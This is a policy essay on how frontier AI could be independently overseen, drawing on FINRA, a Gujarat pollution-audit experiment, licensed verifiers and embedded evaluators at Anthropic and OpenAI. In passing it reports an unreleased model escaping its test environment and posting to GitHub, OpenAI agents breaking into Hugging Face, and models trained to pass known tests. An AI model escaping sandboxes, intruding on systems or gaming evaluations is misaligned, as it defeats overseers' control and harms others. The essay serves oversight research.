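Ayres and Braithwaite wanted outsiders to watch the dealings between a regulator and the firms it regulates. Under a different arrangement, American stockbroking firms fund their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry under government supervision. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier models. Within a week, news broke that the White House was reviewing its own version.

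### How FINRA works

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account, and the 630,000 people registered to work for them. Stock exchanges were already policing themselves when Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934. Congress kept that system, and in the Maloney Act of 1938 it extended self-regulation to trading outside the exchanges. Cook (2023), FINRA's chief executive, described this to a House committee as a deliberate choice not to rely on a federal agency alone. According to the Cato Institute, William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, pictured the exchanges taking the lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun behind the door.

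The SEC has become much more active since then. In 1975 Congress gave it power over more of the self-regulators' rules and disciplinary decisions. Brokers generally had to join a self-regulatory organisation from 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC must approve them. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC, which considers the case afresh, and then to a federal court.

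FINRA's 22-seat board has ten seats for the industry, eleven for the public and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. The public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker.

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives operating revenue of $1.66 billion, of which $991 million came from regulatory fees on member firms. Both figures are net of $150 million in rebates to the firms. The revenue line that includes fines and other penalties came to $77.6 million, less than 5 percent of net revenue, and FINRA (2026) assumes in its budget that it will collect no fines. This removes a temptation to punish firms to raise money. However, the largest fees rise with trading volume and with the firms' income, so FINRA's revenue still depends on how well its members do.

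A broker cannot deprive FINRA of funds by refusing to pay its fees, because a firm that leaves FINRA generally has to leave the business. The fees can still become a political issue. In a letter to Cook, Senator Hagerty (2026) objected to an SEC-approved fee increase of $450 million through 2029 and asked why FINRA had not looked harder at its own expenses, including compensation.

### Whom FINRA punishes

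The most detailed test of FINRA's independence concerns investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and selling securities. They must register with FINRA and follow its rules. Tuch (2015), in *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*, searched FINRA's monthly disciplinary reports from January 2008 to June 2013 for terms such as "merger" and "underwriter", then read the underlying documents in about 500 cases.

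| Sanctioned by FINRA, January 2008 to June 2013 | Total | Investment banking cases |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 4,116 | 18, of whom 10 had wronged clients |
| Firms | 1,645 | 16, or 7 without those that had only failed to keep information barriers |

FINRA did not punish any bankers for advice on public mergers or registered securities offerings, the most important deals they handle. Tuch's *The Untouchables of Self-Regulation*, a summary of the research, concludes that self-regulation of investment bankers has failed.

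A low count of disciplinary actions could also mean that bankers rarely misbehave. Tuch responds that Delaware judges had strongly criticised several bankers' conduct in merger cases, yet none of those bankers had a disciplinary action on record. Other research also pointed to skewed advice and misuse of clients' secrets. Outsiders can't resolve the question by examining the cases FINRA dropped, because FINRA usually announces a case only when it settles.

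Tuch considers regulatory capture as one explanation for FINRA's leniency, but the summary puts more weight on other causes. FINRA lacked expertise in investment banking, its rules were very general, it gave priority to protecting ordinary investors, and it held bankers in high regard. This high regard resembles Kwak's cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss's test would require evidence that the banks acted to bring about the leniency, and none of these causes provides it. Tuch wants to give bankers their own regulator or FINRA unit, but to keep self-regulation because it can set more detailed rules than a government agency can.

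FINRA's defenders reply that counting punishments is the wrong way to judge self-regulation. Responding in June to a review of its enforcement, FINRA (2026) said that it aims to deal with risks before discipline becomes necessary. That may well be right, but it is hard to check. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports a law firm's finding that FINRA's disciplinary actions fell by 22 percent in 2025, to 431, while its fines rose from $59 million to $75 million. The drop in cases could be due to better prevention or less effort, and the larger fines don't help to distinguish the two.

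Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to obey the rules.

A bill in Congress, the Restoring Accountability in Market Supervision Act, would transfer FINRA's rulemaking, examination and enforcement powers to the SEC. Representative Lisa McClain, a Republican, introduced it in April 2025, and a House subcommittee discussed it in March 2026, but it has made little progress. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* quotes a technology executive who says that brokers and advisers he has spoken to would all prefer the SEC because it has fewer rules. SIFMA, the industry's trade association, wants to keep the self-regulatory model and reform it, according to its *HFSC Hearing*. If the executive is right, FINRA is hardly a regulator that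 goes easy on the members who fund it, though it could be strict with small brokers and still lenient with the bankers in Tuch's study.

### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight. AI companies would give it their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether they tried to deceive people or get around their safeguards. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

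Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would have to hire world-class experts and pay for a lot of computing. This is a serious argument, since the FAA and the people who wanted to reform the Atomic Energy Commission both worried about finding enough qualified staff. But FINRA has thousands of payers who can't easily leave, whereas the AI body would begin with a handful of labs. If five labs split the budget equally, any of them could take away a fifth of it by leaving after a bad result, as long as membership was voluntary.

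The safeguards in the essay are federal oversight and independent experts on the board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think more is needed. They compare the plan to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their securities. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but use only non-industry money to define what counts as safe. They would also have companies commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Full public funding, which Tech Trenches recommends in the blog post *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, would end the dependence on the labs but give the politicians who approve the money power over the body.

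The labs would also help to write the first tests. They could steer the body towards dangers they have already dealt with, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer. Hassabis wants the body eventually to write "held-out" tests that the labs have not seen, but sets no date. Tech Trenches would require them from the first day. The labs could still usefully advise on the other tests, since they often know best where their models are dangerous.

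The proposal allows "up to 30 days" for the review but sets no minimum, so a company could submit a model two days before launch and still follow the wording. While the review is voluntary, the company could also withhold a model it expected to fail. Hassabis's remedy is to make the review compulsory later, though the essay does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Kahn reports that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked for independent audits and a clear roadmap from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one.

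Even a compulsory review before release could come too late. The same article describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was not supposed to have access to the wider internet. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in its test environment, then got out and posted a result on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore give evaluators access to models that companies use only internally.

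The body would classify models as "frontier" by their benchmark scores and exempt all others, including most from start-ups and universities. Stigler's theory predicts that established labs would press for a threshold low enough to include their smaller rivals, for whom a month's delay and a compliance team are a heavier burden. They might not need to, because the cost of reaching any given score falls quickly and a fixed threshold would soon include small companies too. Hassabis proposes regular updates as a safeguard. The Washington Examiner piece, by the chief AI officer of a lobbying firm, goes further and argues that member companies should have no control over the threshold. It also proposes that any compulsory scheme end after five years unless Congress renews it.

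Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and open-source AI (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). The essay has no equivalent of FINRA's ban on business ties. Such a rule would be hard to write for AI because so many experts have ties to the labs. Without it, formally independent members could still see most questions as the labs do.

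Finally, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading labs "if deemed necessary". This might be its most valuable power in an emergency, but it could also let competitors agree to stop competing. The essay offers no particular protection against that apart from federal oversight.

### Support, objections and David Sacks

Among Hassabis's rivals, Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. Their approval doesn't show that they expected a lenient regulator. They had a more immediate reason to want a private reviewer with published rules, which would at least be predictable. In June the government had used export controls against Anthropic's newest models and had pressed OpenAI to change a release, and both companies thought the measures excessive.

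Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of AI companies should not set the rules for everyone (Le360, 2026). A seat for open-source developers would partly address this objection, but it would not represent smaller companies that sell closed models, or the public.

Google published its own version of the proposal in July, calling the body the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, explained it to Kevin Frazier in an interview in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Industry would fund this body too, so it could pay computer scientists market salaries. It would supplement testing by government laboratories, not replace it. Frazier raised the suspicion that big technology companies were building a regulatory moat. Walker replied that the designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and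 incentives, and that standards had to keep up with the technology.

The Treasury's version would have the new body report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal, which would let Wall Street firms and AI companies set safety standards jointly. Banks fear AI-driven cyberattacks, so they would have their own reasons to insist on strict tests, though much less reason to insist on tests for biological weapons. In July it was still unclear who would fund the body or what it would test.

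David Sacks also liked the idea at first, saying in July that it had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. In August, during an argument with Dario Amodei, he attacked creating any AI regulatory agency as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China pressed ahead (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*).

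The two positions are compatible if Sacks meant only a government agency, and he did not name Hassabis's plan. But a private body with compulsory tests could create the same queue. When Sacks called in September for worried companies to slow down on their own, he also warned about an AI cartel, and that warning counts against industry self-regulation as well.

### Why a slowdown may need a statute

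Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. A lab may delay its own model, but if five labs agree to delay theirs, customers lose the benefit of competition, and a court may find it hard to tell a safety measure from a way to protect profits. Le360 explains that even an oversight body set up on the industry's own initiative would need a law, partly to protect the companies from accusations of collusion. FINRA has such a law. Sacks prefers that each company slow down on its own, which is legally simple but commercially unlikely, since a lab that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

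A statute would make coordination lawful, but the labs could still use a slowdown to protect their position. A good law would therefore also have to specify who decides whether a slowdown is necessary, and on what evidence.

Congress would also have to legislate before the body could block a model. The Cato Institute explains that Congress generally can't give a private organisation coercive power without government oversight, and that courts expect public officials to keep the final say. In a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, the federal appeals court in Washington concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the decision. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so an AI body would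 probably need government review at least as thorough.

Review takes time, however, and speed was one of the main reasons for choosing a private body. The Cato Institute proposes dividing the work among several smaller bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and one for biology, each under an agency that already knows the field. The bodies would write and run the tests, but the government would either make any decision to block a model or review it before it took effect. Because developers might look for the most lenient body, the proposal includes a common minimum standard.

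FINRA enforces nearly a century of securities law, and AI has no comparable body of federal law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the advocacy group Better Markets, which finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's backing. Better Markets expects an AI version without an agency's backing to be even weaker.

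### The plan in December 2026

Hassabis told Axios in July that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, but in early December it was still a proposal. Ramzanali and Lenhart list it among several ideas under discussion, and report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told President Trump privately that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

In September the heads of the leading AI companies, including Zuckerberg, signed an accord with Trump instead. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The accord leaves open the possibility of later regulation. It therefore gives the companies the voluntary part of Hassabis's plan without the independent body meant to make it credible.

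The competing plans also allow industry funding. A draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers, and has since promised to revise in part, would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Amodei's certification proposal left open a similar arrangement.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will have several other proposals to choose from. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an AI model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has outlined a public authority that would license AI companies and oversee federal testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*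 (2026). The industry would fund that authority too, but through fees for a charter that every AI company would need in order to operate.

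## The Gujarat audit experiment and plans for licensed AI verifiers

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. When the factories could no longer choose and pay their own pollution auditors, the auditors filed far fewer false reports and the factories polluted less.

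### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant with a high potential for pollution had to hire and pay an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and air emissions, and sent a report to the plant and to the state's pollution board. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. To discourage collusion, the rules let the board take away a dishonest auditor's certification and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

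In practice nobody trusted the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a complete audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. Many auditors had evidently skipped some measurements. The board gave the reports only a cursory review because it thought they were useless for enforcement. The industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the board ignored them.

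Duflo and colleagues had engineering colleges repeat some of the auditors' measurements. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit, and the colleges found 59 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just under the limit, but the colleges' readings did not cluster there, so the auditors must have been inventing figures. The colleges' readings would have clustered there too if plants had cleaned up only as much as they had to, or if the industry had captured the board and obtained a limit that it could just meet. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

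### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
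- The engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at their plants than at plants in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap. The gap shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, though they had good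 reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. These plants also had the most to fear from the board, which threatened to close or cut off plants in more than 70 percent of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where a plant was only slightly over. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour where plants expected the board to act on them.

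### Which part deserves the credit

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show what random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. But the new system didn't succeed just by attracting more honest auditors, because several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants they were randomly assigned.

The evidence is weaker for two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonus and the repeated readings. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, but the bonus started for all auditors in the new system at once, so something else may have contributed. Auditors whose readings the colleges had recently repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they expected checks there too.

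Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor could take higher pay without doing more work if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat checks would have less effect if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would keep winning customers. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring anything. The reasoning is convincing, but anyone who adopts a single part for AI is relying on it rather than on the experimental result.

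### Few companies and few evaluators

Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few people are qualified to test them. If three evaluators took turns at five companies, each evaluator would soon return to a company it had already tested, and both would have reasons to stay on good terms. An evaluator also needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason, but longer assignments also give the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

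One possible advantage of a small market is that a well-known auditor has a valuable reputation to lose, which may keep it honest even when its clients hire it. The researchers acknowledge this, but add that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without government oversight.

Repeat checks may be harder to apply to AI than random assignment. An engineer can measure the same chimney again with the same kind of instrument and expect a similar reading. Evaluators have no comparable instrument for measuring whether a model deceives its users, so two honest teams could reach different conclusions. If the teams' pay depended on agreement, each might report what it expected the other to find.

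The experiment shows how auditors behave when someone other than the plants pays them. Because the central fund came from money raised for the study, it also left open whether an industry would tolerate a compulsory levy to pay auditors, although brokers have long paid a levy to FINRA.

### Regulators that companies can choose

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose letting companies keep the right to choose their checkers and relying on government to keep the checkers honest. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in the proposed market. They published a first version in 2019.

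Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI quickly enough, but they do not want to leave the rules to industry standards bodies, because many of the choices are political, such as how much discrimination a hiring system may produce. The public also can't easily get access to the standards these bodies write. They paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents.

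Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government would first set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods could achieve it. Every company in the field would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the government audited their results and suspended or revoked the licences of those that fell short. The competition is meant to attract investment in better ways of testing AI, which Hadfield and Clark doubt governments could develop themselves.

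One example of how licensing could work for frontier models concerns biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which developers had to hire a licensed company to attack their models' safeguards. A group of experts would license companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model did not make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. The experts would judge what counted as high confidence and revise the requirements as they learned more.

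The Gujarat experiment is a reason to worry about this plan. Plants there could also choose among certified auditors, and the board could also revoke an auditor's certificate, but that threat did little when the board rarely checked. Hadfield and Clark do want the government to check constantly, which would serve the same purpose as the colleges' repeat visits. But companies would still prefer the most lenient regulator that could keep its licence. Assigning regulators at random would stop companies from choosing them for leniency, but it would also weaken the competition that is supposed to produce better methods.

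Rare disasters make the government's task even harder. The government can count car accidents and see whether one regulator's clients have too many, but a regulator that tests badly for biological weapons might have a perfect record for years. The expert group would therefore have to judge the quality of the tests.

Hadfield and Clark warn that a market for regulators could fail if only two or three companies were developing a particular type of AI. Each regulator needs several clients, and it has little reason to improve unless it risks losing business to a rival. They suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier. They also hope that regulators could work in many countries, though this would add few clients if the same few companies supplied the whole world. They claim that officials could supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, but this advantage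 disappears if there are only about five companies.

They acknowledge the danger of capture, since a private regulator trying to win business might help a company cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the FAA's supervision of Boeing as failures of government oversight. Their plan would not help a government unwilling to discipline the regulators it licensed.

### Voluntary certification and SB 813

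In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary version. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify that a developer met a heightened standard of care. If a user misused a certified developer's model and caused harm, the developer would be protected from tort liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm. Ball wanted the private bodies to compete on cost, standards and methods of verification, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

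He also wanted them to oversee the whole company instead of approving individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and researchers are studying methods that would let models learn continually. Oversight of the company would cover models it used only internally. It could also catch changes made after a review had begun, as the FAA failed to do when it certified MCAS.

A voluntary scheme works only if the reward is large enough to attract the developers who most need checking. In Gujarat, about 30 percent of the plants filed no report in a typical year, even though they could legally be closed for not filing. Some had shut down or claimed to be exempt, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audits. Protection from lawsuits might attract careful developers first, since they could meet the standard cheaply. It could also deprive the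 public of some information, because lawsuits sometimes make a company's internal records public.

California enacted SB 813 in September 2026, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). An organisation can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an independent verification organisation by demonstrating its expertise, independence and methods. Would-be verifiers must obtain the designation by 2028, but developers do not have to hire a verifier. A designated verifier could therefore still depend on pleasing its customers, as Gujarat's certified auditors did.

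Illinois took almost the opposite approach in SB 315. From 2028, the law will require large frontier developers to be audited annually by someone competent and financially independent of them, but it doesn't specify who approves the auditors. Connecticut's pilot scheme is closer to Ball's idea, since passing verification can give companies some evidence in their favor in civil cases.

Under the FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce would conduct audits every six months. A separate discussion draft from June 2026 would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This may encourage small organisations to enter the market, but Hadfield and Clark point out that rating agencies had similar protection before the financial crisis. Protected verifiers would have less to lose from a careless report, so repeat checks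 would matter more.

### Paying regulators who find nothing wrong

A government might try to keep private regulators alert by paying them for every unsafe company they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market mathematically and finds that these bounties do not work.

In the model, AI companies race to develop a product, and a company that neglects safety moves faster but risks a disaster. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tools for detecting unsafe work, and companies see that decision before they choose how to behave. If a company expects a regulator with good tools to catch unsafe work, it works safely, so the regulator earns no bounty and cannot recover the cost of its tools. Regulators learn to stop investing, and companies go back to neglecting safety.

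Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe work. Suppose the payment is g, good tools cost an extra c, and a careless regulator still has a chance q of catching an unsafe company. A careful regulator deters unsafe work and earns g − c. A careless one oversees two unsafe companies and keeps its payment only if it catches both, so it expects to earn g × q². Being careful pays better when:

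g > c / (1 − q²)

If careless regulators never catch unsafe companies, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of the tools. If they catch them half the time, the payment has to be at least a third higher than that cost.

The researchers also simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copied their more successful peers. Regulators stopped investing in good tools under bounties, but many, though not all, invested under vigilant incentives, and more companies then worked safely when society would want them to. However, very generous payments also made companies cautious when the risks were small and faster progress would have been better for everyone.

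The accuracy bonus in Gujarat resembles a vigilant incentive, because an auditor could earn it by correctly reporting that a plant was clean. But the model leaves out the main problem in Gujarat. It matches companies with regulators, so companies cannot shop for a lenient one, and a careless regulator overlooks violations but never lies about them. It also assumes that the government can discover what a regulator missed, which Bova and colleagues acknowledge would require strong monitoring by the government itself. With five AI companies, one failed regulator could affect a fifth of the market before anyone learned from the mistake.

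### A common fund and the right to say "insufficient evidence"

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues published the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and an administrator they did not control would choose and pay the verifiers. The researchers work in AI evaluation, a field that would gain from a compulsory fund, but their design would also restrict what verifiers could earn, for example by barring them from selling advice to the companies they checked.

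| | Ordinary Gujarat audits | Gujarat experiment | Regulatory markets | Common fund for AI verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The plant | The researchers, at random | The company, from a licensed list | A committee, after competing bids |
| Who pays | The plant | A fund raised for the study | The company | A fund financed by compulsory fees |
| What sets the pay | The market | A flat fee, later adjusted for accuracy | The market | Completed stages of work, whatever the findings |
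| Who checks the checker | The board, rarely | Colleges, which repeated 20 percent of readings | The government, by auditing results | An oversight body, partly through random reviews |

The committee would choose verifiers mainly for their competence, and could rotate the work where several were equally qualified. Choosing by competence makes sense when few people can do a particular test, since a random draw might select someone who can't. But it gives the committee discretion, and companies or verifiers could lobby its members. Companies would have no vote, and could object to a verifier only over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

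The plan also sets money aside for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original verifiers could veto them. The oversight body would review a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints. It could pause a verifier's new assignments after serious or repeated failures. These measures are close to the checks in Gujarat, though reviewing a file may reveal less than repeating the test. Verifiers would earn nothing extra for finding more faults, which avoids the bounties that failed in Bova's model.

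No payment rule can fix the shortage of independent evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that today's evaluators and the staff of frontier companies are heavily overlapping groups, who often share friends and ideas about risk. These ties make what Kwak calls cultural capture likely, and assigning evaluators at random from such a group would not prevent it. Kalkar and colleagues recommend training and certifying people from other fields. They also want verifiers to assess AI in schools, workplaces and public services, which would bring in far more customers. But a verifier who can assess an AI tutor may be unable to test a frontier model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so the market for verifying frontier models could stay small.

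The plans' most useful proposal for dealing with withheld information is to let a verifier report that the evidence was insufficient. A verifier would list in advance the evidence it needed, and an arbitration authority would settle any dispute over access. The final report would separate what passed, what failed and what the verifier could not assess. A company could no longer obtain a clean result by refusing to hand over evidence. In Gujarat, auditors who had apparently not measured the pollution still supplied a figure, usually one just under the limit. A recognised way to report missing evidence would at least have given an honest auditor an alternative.

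The effect would depend on how regulators, courts and insurers interpreted a finding, which Kalkar and colleagues want to leave to them. If a regulator treated insufficient evidence more leniently than a failure, a company expecting to fail would do better to withhold the evidence. If the regulator treated the two alike, a verifier could delay a safe product by asking for too much evidence, which is why the advance plan and the arbitrator matter.

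A verifier also has to know that information is missing. The FAA's engineers could have asked for the results of Boeing's ten-second simulator test, but nobody had told them the test existed. Kalkar and colleagues would let verifiers interview a developer's staff and examine its testing records, which would give them a better chance of finding such a result than the FAA had.

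## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators can learn what a developer hasn't told them by working in its offices, where they can look through internal systems and talk to the staff. Dario Amodei proposed this in an essay of 12 September 2026, in which he also urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes him as wanting "embedded evaluators who have employee-like access" to verify safety practices and report incidents. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that he named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as suitable for the job.

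Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. OpenAI was under pressure because in July its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later in September, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers audits and board oversight. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

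How much an embedded evaluator can reduce a company's information advantage depends on what it may see and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA.

### METR's access at Anthropic

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is best known for estimating the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete on its own, measured by how long they take a human.

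On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the risks of misaligned AI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's report. This may be more useful than the hardware, because employees might mention problems in conversation, as someone at Boeing might have mentioned the ten-second simulator test to an outsider at the next desk.

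Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove passages from a report before publication, but only if they fall into narrowly defined categories. According to UA.News, these categories include the three subjects that CNA lists as off limits. METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself.

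So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on this basis.
2. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
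3. Evaluators in the third tier have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

An evaluator in the first tier could discover something alarming and have no right to tell anyone. Secrecy about weapons is easier to defend than secrecy about most subjects, because a detailed report might help an attacker. Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. But a company that must approve a report can also block one merely because it is embarrassing.

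The right to contest redactions is better than silence, since readers at least learn that something is missing and that a knowledgeable person wanted it in. But if Anthropic insists on a redaction, the passage stays out. Feinstein had more power when the CIA cut too much from the Senate's report on the agency's interrogations, because she could delay publication and attack it from the Senate floor. Anthropic invited METR in partly to reassure the public, and a public quarrel would do the opposite, so METR has leverage only as long as it is willing to quarrel.

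Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners at the largest banks. But those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because employee-level access would give them as much to read as an employee has, and they would spend most of their time keeping up.

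METR's work at OpenAI gives his objection some support. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A longer stay would help, but an evaluator who can open any file still has to choose which ones to read. Wagner's point about regulators being overwhelmed with paper applies here even if the company is being generous with access.

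### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had already tried a small version of embedded evaluation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore can't tell whether such a summary is complete. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

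On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will run separate assessments of alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish what it finds.

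Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, points out that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which OpenAI employees the team meets. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

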